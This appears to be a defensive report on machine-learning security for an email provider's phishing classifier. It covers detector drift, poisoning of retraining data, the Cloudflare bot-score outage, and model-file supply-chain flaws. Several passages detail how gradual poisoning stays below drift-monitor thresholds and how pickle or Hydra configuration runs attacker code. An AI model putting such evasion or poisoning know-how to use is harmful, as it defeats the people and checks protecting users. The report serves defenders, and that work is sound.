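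Recent studies cover longer periods. For *McNdroid* (2026), Kamol, Lopez and colleagues collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and trained six kinds of model on the 2013 apps alone. *Moirae* (2026) also covers Android malware, and *AsmRAG* (2026) includes a test of EMBER, a Windows malware detector. For *DRIFT* (2026), Lee, Jung and Jeong studied the domain names that malware generates in bulk to contact its operators. These names change too fast for blocklists. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) covers fraud, and *AURA* (2026) covers malicious email.

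| Target | Source | Early result | Late result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, six models | Kamol and colleagues | F1 of 0.89–0.92 in 2014 | 0.28–0.36 on average in 2018–2025 |
| Android malware, CL-Malware detector | *Moirae* | 92% accuracy in 2017 | 62% in 2021 |
| Windows malware, EMBER | *AsmRAG* | F1 of 0.95 in mid-2023 | 0.91 in the second half of 2024 |
| Malicious domains, two older detectors | Lee and colleagues | About 4% of good domains flagged in 2020 | 11–12% in 2025 |
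| Fraud, model without retraining | *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* | F1 of 0.27 in the first test window | 0.20 in the fourth |
| Phishing email | *AURA* | F1 of 0.98 in 2017 | 0.92 in 2025 |

Every detector got worse, but by very different amounts. Some of the worst figures need careful interpretation. In the tests by Kamol and colleagues, one of the six models had an average F1 of only 0.36 from 2018 onwards, but it still ranked a random malicious app above a random benign one about 84% of the time. This suggests that an outdated alarm threshold caused part of the decline, and that a new threshold might recover some of the loss without retraining.

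Tests of the same detector can also give different results. *Moirae* reports an F1 of 0.60 in 2021 for DroidEvolver, an older detector, while *MARD* (2026) reports 0.14 for the same year. Each paper also presents a new method, built on language-model agents, that stays fairly stable through 2021. The training data of a language model trained after 2021 may have included information about these malware families, which would be a new form of the error Pendlebury and colleagues described.

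The decline looks milder for phishing. A page detector in *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) lost about 10% on sites from January 2026, although its training data was nearly five years old. Fernando and Komninos (2026) still warn in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* that phishing detectors slowly become obsolete as fraudsters change their methods. The *AURA* scores offer the mail provider only limited reassurance, because that test set pairs each year's phishing with legitimate mail from Enron, which collapsed in 2001, so only the phishing gets newer. Pendlebury and colleagues warn against mixing periods in this way, since a classifier may learn to tell old messages from new ones.

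Legitimate data changes a great deal. Lee and colleagues note that about a third of the entries on a list of the million most popular domains change within a year. One of their examples of a false alarm is "hexieshaanxi", a legitimate Chinese domain whose letter sequences are unusual in English. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of malicious domains their model missed rose from 4.0% to 6.7%, but its false alarm rate rose more, from 3.3% to 9.7%, which adds about 64,000 false alarms for every million legitimate domains. Kamol and colleagues found that legitimate apps had moved further from their 2013 patterns than malware had.

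Attackers cause some of the ageing and ordinary software developers cause the rest, and a falling F1 score does not distinguish between them. Huang and colleagues could reply that evasion is a separate attack technique that security assessments already cover. This reply works better for malware rewritten to get past a particular detector than for malware that an old detector misses even though the malware's writers had never heard of it. The detector's owner is just as exposed in the second case, so the agencies' broader category is more useful for that kind of decay.

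Retraining slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In the fraud study, retrained models had F1 scores 6% to 10% higher than the static model's, but they still got worse over time. Lee and colleagues found that detectors trained on 2023 data started well and deteriorated within a year or two. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) warns that classifiers may not remain consistent even with retraining.

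Fresh labels can make a large difference. Kamol and colleagues tested one adaptation method that chose 400 apps a month for labelling and retrained on them, and its F1 was 0.71 for 2018 to 2025. The best model that never adapted scored 0.36 on the same features, and 0.48 when it combined several kinds of features. Another adaptation method scored 0.21. The provider needs somebody to supply correct labels and can't assume that everyone who offers them is honest.

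### Attackers in the retraining loop

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, showed how an attacker could use retraining against a detector of unusual network traffic. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data normally varies most. If the columns of *P* are those directions and *y* is a new traffic measurement with the average removed, the detector raises an alarm when

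‖*y* − *PP*ᵀ*y*‖² > *Q*

The left side measures how much of the traffic the normal directions do not explain, and *Q* is the alarm limit. An attacker who plans to flood a route first sends junk traffic along it in varying amounts. At the next retraining, PCA treats this variation as normal and tilts one of its directions towards the route.

Suppose a network has two links, and traffic normally varies along link A. A flood of size 10 on link B then has a squared unexplained part of 10² = 100. If poisoning has tilted the normal direction 60 degrees towards B, that value falls to (10 × cos 60°)² = 25, and the same flood may no longer trigger an alarm.

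Rubinstein and colleagues found that small amounts of junk traffic could compromise the detector and that moderate amounts brought it close to random guessing. Their defence used robust statistics, which give less weight to extreme values. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, by the same team, describes a slower version called the Boiling Frog attack. The attacker starts with very little junk traffic and adds more after each retraining, so each new batch looks almost normal to a detector that has already learned from the previous one. This takes moderately longer than a sudden attack but needs much less junk traffic.

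Gradual poisoning does not always succeed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested it on neural networks that monitor industrial equipment and keep learning while in use. The poisoning could hide only attacks of limited types and sizes.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* gives mathematical limits for a simpler detector, which keeps a running average of its data and raises an alarm for any point further than *r* from that average. A short calculation shows why such limits exist. Suppose an attacker supplies a share ν of the data and always places his points at the very edge of what the detector accepts. His points pull the average towards him and legitimate ones pull it back, so it settles at a distance *d* from its original position, where

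ν*r* = (1 − ν)*d*, or *d* = *r* × ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the average by only about 5% of *r*. To get a point accepted that was 3*r* from the original average, he must move the average by 2*r*, which requires two thirds of the data.

The limit disappears if the detector does not learn from points it flags. As the average moves, the detector starts to flag legitimate points too, so they no longer pull the average back and the attacker can keep shifting it. The operator can prevent this by suspending updates when false alarms rise. The centroid study concludes that poisoning works well when nothing constrains the attacker, but that suitable constraints can make it arbitrarily difficult.

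A gang may send a tiny share of all user reports to a phishing classifier and still send nearly every report about messages that imitate one small bank. The provider should therefore limit how much any group of accounts can contribute on one subject, as well as in total.

An attacker can also target the drift monitor. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes two ways of doing this in fraud detection. Attackers can change how they commit fraud while still matching the statistical profile of legitimate transactions, so a monitor that doesn't use labels detects nothing. They can also poison what the model learns, and monitors that depend on labels are then unreliable because the labels arrive late. In either case, it helps to have analysts label a random sample that no outsider can influence.

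Third, an attacker could trigger the monitor on purpose. If every alarm starts an automatic retraining run, an attacker who has planted bad data can choose when the model learns from it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes a safer procedure. Software retrains the model only if three conditions hold, based on evidence such as whether labels are available and whether the current model's performance has measurably declined. If the monitor detects drift but the conditions are not met, the software alerts a person. A retrained model must pass a two-stage trial, called a canary evaluation, before full deployment, and the operator returns to the old model if the new one does worse.

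This procedure also guards against retraining on data corrupted by an upstream fault. It protects less well against poisoned user reports, because a poisoned model will appear to do well if the provider uses those same reports to judge the trial.

### Does a sudden change mean an attack?

NSA and its partners give operators a rule for telling drift from poisoning. Slow, gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want to alter a model's behaviour quickly and significantly. There are easy exceptions in every direction:

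| | Nobody intended harm | Somebody intended harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A merger moves staff to a new login page | An intruder rewrites the URL feed |
| Gradual | Legitimate companies adopt new styles of domain name | A gang runs a Boiling Frog attack |

The part of the rule about sudden shifts also depends on how often harmless changes happen. Suppose software upgrades, new customers and marketing campaigns cause 40 sudden shifts a year in the provider's data, and an attacker causes one. Then only one in 41 sudden shifts is an attack. The security team should probably still look at all of them, since an attack could cost far more than 40 short investigations, but it should not start by assuming somebody broke in.

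The gradual half is more dangerous, because an attacker who knows the rule can simply slow down. Suppose the monitor sorts the 50,000 messages that enter retraining each week into those with a QR code and those without. A gang with many accounts wants the classifier to treat QR codes as normal in legitimate mail, and it raises their share from 20% to 40% in ten weekly steps. These are the resulting values of PSI, for which the usual thresholds are 0.1 and 0.25:

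| Weekly step | Share with a QR code | PSI against the previous week | PSI against the starting week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.0024 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 30% | 0.0019 | 0.054 |
| 7 | 34% | 0.0018 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.0017 | 0.196 |

If a monitor compares each week only with the previous one, PSI stays far below the alarm threshold even though the share has doubled. For small changes, PSI grows roughly with the square of the change, so ten equal steps together produce about 100 times the PSI of one step. Measured against a fixed reference window, PSI passes 0.1 at the seventh step. It ends at 0.196, so a team that acts only at 0.25 would not respond.

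A significance test would do better than PSI here, because with 50,000 messages in each window, chance alone would rarely produce a two-point change. But the gang could instead raise the share by 0.2 points a week, which is well within random variation. At that rate it would need 100 weeks, nearly two years, to reach 40%, so good monitoring would still deter many fraudsters by slowing them down.

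A fixed reference produces more false alarms. Suppose a large customer joins in the third week of the year, and its ordinary mail permanently raises the share of messages with QR codes from 20% to 35%. PSI against the first week rises to 0.115 and stays there. A monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would raise one alarm if it compared each week with the previous one, but 50 by the end of the year if it always compared with the first week. After a few of these alarms, engineers would stop paying attention, and the gang could add its own QR codes without triggering any alarm that wasn't already firing.

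The problem gets worse as the reference data ages. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those of 2013. The average KS distance across features that describe an app's structure rose from 0.0006 within 2013 to 0.14 in 2025. A detector's owner would have seen large, persistent differences from 2013, many of them due to ordinary changes in how developers write apps.

The provider can run both comparisons, sending week-on-week alarms to the engineers on call and running the fixed-window comparison once a month. When the monthly comparison raises an alarm, an analyst checks a sample of the messages behind it. If the new customer explains the change, she can start a new reference window, but she should keep the old one and record why she replaced it. Otherwise the gang could get part of its change accepted at every reset. Testing each new model on a set of trusted messages that users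 can't contribute to would also help, because successful poisoning should change some of the model's answers.

### How a permission change broke Cloudflare's bot detection

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to give every request a bot score, which customers can use to block automated visitors. On 18 November 2025, a faulty input file for this model caused the company's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account, which allows a reconstruction:

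1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began to change user permissions on a ClickHouse database cluster. The aim was to control more precisely what each user's queries could do.
2. Every few minutes, software asked this cluster for the columns of a certain table, in order to list the features (input traits) that the bot model should use. The query gave the table's name without saying which database to look in. It had always returned one set of columns because users could see only a database called `default`. With the new permissions, it also returned columns from the underlying database, `r0`.
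3. The software wrote these duplicates into the model's feature file and sent the file to every machine in the network.
4. The program that used the file had reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60, so the limit had seemed generous, but the bad file exceeded it.
5. On Cloudflare's newer proxy, the software that routes traffic, the program crashed and visitors got error pages. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero.

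Cloudflare says the duplicates "more than" doubled the number of rows. But about 60 features would have had to more than triple to exceed 200, so the published figures leave out some detail.

On the older proxy, customers who used the scores to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. Cloudflare's email security product also temporarily lost a source of IP reputation data, which made its spam detection less accurate, though the company saw no critical effect on customers.

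Engineers first suspected a very large denial-of-service attack. The cluster was being updated gradually, so each run of the query might produce a good or bad file, and the whole network repeatedly recovered and failed. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it runs on other companies' servers. The first errors on customer traffic appeared at 11:28. By 13:37 the team was working on restoring an earlier feature file, and at 14:24 it stopped the software from producing new ones. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

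The agencies' rule would have pointed to an attack here too, because the change was very abrupt. Their list of causes for drift is more helpful, because it includes changes in the upstream data pipeline, such as a switch from miles to kilometres. Huang and colleagues would class the outage as a malfunction, which is right about the cause. But websites lost a defence against bots, and many visitors could not reach them. A security assessor who leaves such failures to safety colleagues will overestimate how well the defence works. It makes more sense to record that a security control stopped working even though nobody attacked the system.

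A simple input check could have caught the bad file before it left the database team's systems. The software that wrote the file could have checked that every feature name was unique and that the total was close to the usual 60. If either test failed, it could have kept the previous file and alerted an engineer. The machines that received the file could have run the same check. Cloudflare plans to treat the configuration files it generates as cautiously as files from users.

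Before the change, column-level lineage might have shown the database engineers that the bot model depended on this query, if the lineage tool recorded queries about table structure as well as queries for data. Afterwards, software that compared each lineage record with the previous one could have reported that features now came from `r0` as well as `default`. A hash or signature would not have helped, because the bad file was exactly what Cloudflare's own software had produced.

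A drift monitor on the bot scores would have detected the change as soon as every score on the older proxy became zero, but customers would already have been blocking real visitors. Sending each file to a few machines first would have contained the damage better. Cloudflare distributes the file quickly because attackers change tactics quickly, so a trial period would delay the response to new attacks, but even one five-minute cycle might have been long enough to see those machines crash.

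The company also plans to review how its proxy modules handle errors. This is a security decision for a bot detector, because attackers have a reason to make its model fail to load if the detector then lets all traffic through. If it blocks all traffic instead, any faulty file can take customers' websites offline. Continuing to use the last valid file avoids both problems for a while, but leaves the model a few minutes or hours out of date.

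## How vulnerable components are found and ranked

Cloudflare's engineers had written the software that broke its bot detection, so they could find and fix the fault the same day. The mail provider wrote almost none of the software that serves its classifier. When a library has a flaw, the provider has to learn of it from somebody else, check whether it runs an affected version, and decide how soon to update.

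### Layers and dependencies

The software around a model comes in layers, and different people usually maintain each one.

| Layer | Its job in the phishing classifier | Examples | What an inventory can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python packages | Turn text into numbers and do the arithmetic of training | PyTorch, NumPy | Packages that other packages bring in |
| Data loaders | Bring in user reports and the URL feed | Apache Kafka, Apache Spark | Plug-ins for particular sources |
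| Model files | Hold the classifier's numbers and settings | A `.pt` or `.safetensors` file | Code that runs while the file loads |
| Inference server | Answers requests over the network | vLLM, Ray Serve | Whether outsiders can reach it |
| Orchestration tools | Start each step of the weekly retraining in order | Apache Airflow, Kubeflow | The passwords and keys they hold |
| Containers | Bundle the software with its system libraries | Ready-made images from NVIDIA | Libraries inherited from the base image |
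| GPU drivers | Let the software use graphics processors | NVIDIA's driver | The driver itself, which sits on the host machine |

A direct dependency is a package that a project's own files list. A transitive dependency comes along because another package needs it.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts direct and transitive dependencies for 48 open-source projects that together fill every role in a large AI system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the transitive packages add another 309 million, nearly four times as many. The mail provider would run only some of these projects, so its total would be smaller. But the count leaves out GPU drivers and the operating system, which package managers don't track, and for C and C++ projects it includes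 only direct dependencies.

Containers make the list harder to compile. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that engineers can build one image on top of several others and install packages from several sources, in which case no single file declares everything inside. More than half of the code in the 48 projects belongs to shared infrastructure of this sort, where one flaw can affect data collection, training and serving at once.

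Package files often give a range of acceptable versions, such as "2.0 or later". Mahon and Hou (2025), in *PyPitfall*, examined the dependencies of 378,573 packages on PyPI, the public index for Python software. They found 4,655 packages (1.2%) that explicitly require at least one version with a known vulnerability, and 141,044 (37%) that permit one. An installer normally picks the newest version in the range, which may well be safe, so the second figure overstates the risk.

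Teams often pin exact dependency versions in a lock file so that every installation is the same. This protects the provider from a bad new release, but it also keeps an old flaw in place until somebody updates the file.

The PyPI figures cover Python software in general, and machine-learning projects may do better or worse. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examines language-model projects. It summarizes earlier research, which found that vulnerabilities in Python packages often went unidentified for years and that many projects in the ecosystems of the deep-learning frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch relied on a few critical packages.

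### Why loading a model can run code

A model file sounds like passive data, but opening one can run a program. This can happen in at least three ways.

The best-known way to make a model file run malicious code is through pickle, a format in Python's standard library for saving objects. A pickle file holds a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loader carries them out in order. Most of them only create numbers, lists and similar data. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangerous ones into three groups: those that import a function or class from the user's installed software, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. Harmless files use these instructions to reassemble the model's layers, but an attacker can use them to import a function that runs system commands and call it with commands of their own.

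All this happens before the model makes any predictions, so testing its answers comes too late to prevent it. PyTorch, whose files contain pickle data, now loads only a model's weights (the learned numbers) by default. Programs that use an older version or turn this protection off still face the original risk.

Custom code is more visible. When standard libraries don't support a model's design, its publisher may put Python files next to the weights. Hugging Face's main library runs these files only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. An engineer can read the code first, but the publisher can change it later, so the provider should load only the exact revision it reviewed. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study by Siddiq and colleagues, which found that ways to run remote code were pervasive in model loading.

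Configuration metadata is the least obvious route. A program that loads a model needs to know how many layers to build and of what kind, so some libraries let the configuration name the class (a template for an object) to create. If the program creates whatever class the configuration names, whoever writes the configuration can choose which code runs.

### The flaws in NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this weakness in three open-source libraries. All three pass settings to a function called `instantiate` in Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. An attack would work like this:

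1. The attacker publishes a model, perhaps a modified copy of a popular one, and changes its settings so that they name a dangerous function instead of a class.
2. A user loads the model in the normal way.
3. The library reads the settings and hands them to Hydra without checking them.
4. Hydra accepts the name of any function as well as any class. It calls the attacker's choice with arguments that also come from the settings, and the code runs with the user's permissions.

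| Library | Publisher and use | Where the settings are | Fix | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA; builds many kinds of model | A file inside the model archive | Version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) | Over 700 models on Hugging Face |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce; forecasts series such as sales figures | A file next to the weights | 31 July 2025 (CVE-2026-22584) | Hundreds of thousands of downloads |
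| FlexTok | Apple and the Swiss institute EPFL; processes images | A file next to the weights, or the weights file's own metadata | June 2025 (no CVE listed) | Tens of thousands of downloads |

The NeMo flaw seems to have existed since at least 2020. Unit 42 told all the publishers about the flaws in April 2025, and by December it had found no sign of anyone using them in an attack. Palo Alto Networks sells the product used to find them, so it gains from publicity, but the publishers changed their code in response to Unit 42's reports.

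The fixes differ in strength. Hydra's maintainers wrote a blocklist, which checks the name in the settings against a list of dangerous functions. Python often makes one function available under several names, so an attacker can use a name that isn't on the list. Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely on the blocklist alone. NVIDIA instead wrote an allowlist of expected code, and NeMo also looks up each name and checks what it refers to. This is much harder to bypass, but NVIDIA has to update the list as the library grows.

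Other libraries may have the same problem. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra. Many of those probably use it safely, for example with settings that outsiders can't change.

Pickle also causes flaws in official libraries. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes one in Transformers4Rec, NVIDIA's library for recommendation systems. The library loaded saved models unsafely, which could have let an attacker run code with full administrator rights.

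### What safetensors removes

Safetensors is a file format from Hugging Face that stores a model's weights and one block of descriptive text. The format has no instructions for importing or calling anything, so it avoids the largest danger of pickle, which is that reading the weights can run code from the file.

Using safetensors doesn't make the rest of the model's folder safe. Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors files, and both were vulnerable because of how they handled the settings. A publisher can also put custom code next to a safetensors file. Unit 42 adds that JFrog, another security company, found ordinary software flaws in programs that use the newer formats, and that Hugging Face did not flag safetensors or NeMo files as possibly unsafe.

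A model's weights can also be harmful. Saving a poisoned model as safetensors does not remove its backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights.

A team that needs a model available only in pickle can convert it to safetensors, but the conversion program normally has to load the pickle first. The team should do this on an isolated machine with no passwords, customer data or network connection, and copy out only the converted file.

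### How well model scanners work

Pickle is less common than it was but is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle in 929 of them (9.3%), which held 9,544 pickle-based files. Some came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

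Hugging Face scans such files and shows the results to users. It had labelled 5,840 of the files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no valid result for the other 685. The researchers inspected all the "unsafe" files and those without a valid result by hand and found nothing malicious, so every "unsafe" label was a false alarm.

The researchers then tested scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. ModelScan looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, while Fickling accepts only those on a short list of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches. DITTO is the researchers' own scanner.

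| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only files that the scanner managed to read, so they overstate ModelScan's performance. It missed seven malicious files, or 8.4% of those it read, so it must have read about 83 of the 92 and left about nine unexamined. A provider could refuse every file that ModelScan can't read, but together with the false alarms, that would block about a quarter of the harmless files in the test.

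All three older scanners failed on seven files that hid pickle data in places where a machine-learning framework would find it but the scanners did not. They also raise false alarms because they assess a file mainly by the names of the functions it imports, and the same function can be harmless or dangerous. Rebuilding some popular image models, for example, requires a Python function that fetches a named part of an object, but an attacker could use the same function to get hold of something dangerous.

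DITTO lets the framework find the pickle data as usual, then follows the instructions without executing the dangerous ones. It uses a language model to assess whether the relevant steps look like ordinary object rebuilding. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the other tools.

The results for DITTO warrant some caution because its developers also assembled the test, including two attacks they had devised. The results also depend on which language model DITTO uses. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, a small, older model, but made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker could also write text into a file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues report that DITTO withstood a preliminary test of this, but they concede that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

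False alarms matter more in practice than in the test, where 9% of the files were malicious. If the provider checks 1,000 pickle models and one is malicious, an engineer would have to find it among about 287 false alarms at PickleScan's false-alarm rate, or about seven at DITTO's.

Another option is a restricted loader, which opens the file but blocks any function that isn't on an approved list. One such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. Refusing pickle altogether is probably easier for a provider that needs only one language model, since more than 90% of the popular new repositories don't use it.

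### Making the inventory

The provider needs a list of the other software it runs before it can check that software for known flaws. Two widely used SBOM formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. CycloneDX has also been able to describe models and datasets since 2023, and SPDX since 2024, so a single file in either format can serve as both SBOM and AI-BOM.

Suppose the provider uses NeMo to turn voicemail into text that the classifier can check. The SBOM entry for the library would list its name, version, supplier, hash and a standard identifier such as `pkg:pypi/nemo-toolkit@2.3.1`. The AI-BOM entry for the speech model would list its publisher, version, hash, the model it was adapted from and, if the publisher disclosed them, its training datasets.

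Software can generate an SBOM from a project's package files or from the finished container. The second method is usually better for security because it also finds the system libraries that came with the base image. Neither method normally finds the GPU driver on the host machine, so someone has to scan the hosts as well.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI-BOMs document individual items without connecting them into a full dependency graph. For instance, an adapter is a small set of extra weights that works properly only with the exact model it was trained on. If an engineer updates that model, no package manager will report that the adapter no longer fits.

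### Matching versions to known flaws

A scanner compares the inventory with one or more vulnerability databases. For the NeMo flaw, OSV's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025), a record in an open database, lists every version before 2.3.2 as affected. The provider has version 2.3.1, so the scanner finds a match.

Small differences in the data can cause this comparison to miss a match. The same record also lists individual versions, including 2.3.0 and 2.3.1 but not 2.2.0. A scanner that uses only this list would miss 2.2.0, although it falls within the range. The record identifies NeMo by its code repository, while the SBOM uses the Python package name, so the scanner needs a mapping between the two.

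Scanners also produce false matches. Companies that distribute Linux often fix a flaw in an old version of a library without changing its main version number, so a simple scanner will keep reporting the flaw.

A vulnerability database can't be used to identify a flaw that has no entry yet. Salesforce repaired Uni2TS in July 2025, but the flaw's CVE number begins with 2026, and CVE numbers contain the year of assignment or publication. For at least five months, a scanner that relied on CVEs would probably have found nothing wrong with an old copy of Uni2TS, and it might never flag an old copy of FlexTok.

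### Severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how bad a flaw is on a scale from 0 to 10. Many records still use version 3.1, although version 4.0 came out in 2023. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the calculation is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

The score is the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. *AV* (attack vector) is 0.85 if the attack works over the network and 0.55 if it requires local access. *AC* (attack complexity) is 0.77 for an easy attack, and *PR* (privileges required) is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account. *UI* (user interaction) is 0.85 if the attack requires no action by a user and 0.62 if it does. *C*, *I* and *A* measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and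 availability, and each is 0.56 for a serious loss.

OSV rates the NeMo flaw as easy to exploit over the network, without an account or any action by a user, and as causing serious losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. These ratings give an exploitability of 3.89 and an impact of 5.87, for a score of 9.8, or "critical". But a user has to load the malicious file on their own machine. If an assessor changes the attack vector (*AV*) to local and user interaction (*UI*) to required, exploitability falls to 1.83 and the score to 7.8, or "high".

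According to TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*, NVIDIA's own score was 7.8. Other combinations of answers also give 7.8, so NVIDIA may have reasoned differently. TechRadar gives 9.8 for Uni2TS, which has nearly the same weakness, though Unit 42 describes that flaw as "high" too.

The better score depends on how an organization loads models. A score of 7.8 fits better if an engineer at the mail provider downloads a speech model once a year and loads it by hand, while 9.8 is closer for a company website that automatically loads any model its customers upload.

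### The chance of an attack

Unlike a CVSS base score, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, runs EPSS and updates the estimates daily, using evidence such as whether anyone has published working attack code.

EPSS covers attacks anywhere in the world, so a score of 2% doesn't mean that the mail provider has a 2% chance of a break-in. Attackers may never try its servers, or may try and fail.

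Ignoring every flaw with a low EPSS score would be a mistake, because many small probabilities can combine into a large one. If the provider has 300 different flaws with an EPSS of 0.5% each, and they are independent, the chance that attackers will try to exploit at least one of them somewhere within 30 days is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or 78%.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list records flaws that attackers have already used, so the provider doesn't need to forecast whether a listed flaw will be exploited. Absence from the list is much weaker evidence that a flaw hasn't been exploited, because somebody has to notice an attack, identify the flaw and report it. Only flaws with a CVE number can appear, so CISA can't list a malicious model file, even if many people have loaded it.

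### Reachability and VEX

A vulnerable package may sit unused on a disk. Reachability analysis tests whether an attacker could get to the flawed code, and an engineer can do it in stages:

- Does any running program load the package?
- Does the program call the flawed function?
- Can an outsider influence what the function receives?

NeMo's flawed code runs whenever somebody loads a model in the usual way, so the first two answers are yes for any provider that uses NeMo. The third depends on where the provider gets its models. An attacker has little opportunity if the provider only loads one file and checks its hash against that of a copy its engineers have reviewed.

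Software can trace many of these connections automatically, but Python makes this difficult because a program can choose a function by name while it is running, as Hydra does. A tool may therefore miss a path to a function. An engineer can be more confident that no path exists if nothing imports the package, and more confident still if she deletes the package and everything continues to work.

Suppliers can save their customers some of this work. In a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document, a supplier gives the status of its product for a particular flaw: affected, not affected, fixed, or under investigation. For example, the maker of the provider's inference server might include a library with a known flaw but state that the server is not affected because it never calls the flawed function. The provider's scanner can then hide the finding.

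A VEX statement is only as reliable as the supplier's analysis, and it applies only to the versions it names. If the provider's engineers add a script that calls the vulnerable function, the statement no longer holds. The provider should therefore keep a record of hidden findings and review them when it changes the container.

### Ranking three findings

Suppose a Monday scan of the mail provider's systems gives these results. The second column of numbers is the EPSS estimate.

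| Finding | CVSS | EPSS | On the KEV list? | Can an attacker reach it? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a training library that somebody left in the serving container | 9.8 | 1% | No | No; nothing imports the library | 3 |
| A flaw in the inference server | 7.5 | 40% | Yes | Yes, from the internet | 1 |
| A pickle model from an unknown publisher | None | None | Not eligible | Yes, once an engineer loads it | 2 |

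The inference server comes first because attackers are already using the flaw and can reach the machine. A flaw that lets anyone on the network easily read the server's data, but not change it or stop the service, scores 7.5, yet for a company that handles private mail it is about as serious as a flaw can be. Engineers should install the update that day or take the server off the public internet until they can. They should also search the logs for signs of an earlier break-in, because the update won't remove an intruder who is already inside.

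The model comes second, although it has no score. CVE numbers identify flaws in products, and a malicious file isn't a flaw in pickle, which is working as its designers intended. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code when loaded. Moving the file somewhere nobody will open it takes a minute, so an engineer should do that straight away, even before starting on the server. Finding a replacement or converting the model can wait.

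That order assumes nobody has loaded the model yet. If an engineer loaded it on Friday, on a machine that holds passwords for the production servers, an intruder may already be in the provider's systems, and the security team should investigate the model at the same time as the server.

The training library is the least urgent, despite its near-maximum severity score. Engineers can remove it from the container at the next release. But they should check whether the weekly retraining job uses the same library in another container, where it would be reachable. That job reads messages that anyone can send, so the flaw might then rank near the top.

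A team that ranked by CVSS alone would work on the library first and the server second, and the model wouldn't be on its list.

### The National Vulnerability Database in 2026

Many scanners take their information from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST staff tried to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE until April 2026 (NIST, 2026). CVE submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Staff processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

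Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to certain groups of CVEs, the first being those on the KEV list (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST still lists other CVEs in its database, but labels them "lowest priority" and does not analyse them immediately. It has also set aside its backlog of CVEs from before March 2026, and no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the organisation that submitted the CVE supplied one. NIST admits that the criteria may miss some serious flaws and invites users to email requests for analysis.

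This probably matters more for small machine-learning libraries than for well-known products. If nobody has exploited a flaw in a forecasting library, the NVD could take a long time to list the affected versions, and a scanner that uses only the NVD may miss it. The provider should therefore use a second source such as OSV. The provider will also have fewer chances to compare two scores for the same flaw, which is how the disagreement over NeMo was found.

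The number of new CVEs is still growing. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported more than 67,000 by 18 September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November that the total had passed 100,000. Either the pace roughly doubled in two months or the two counts used different methods.

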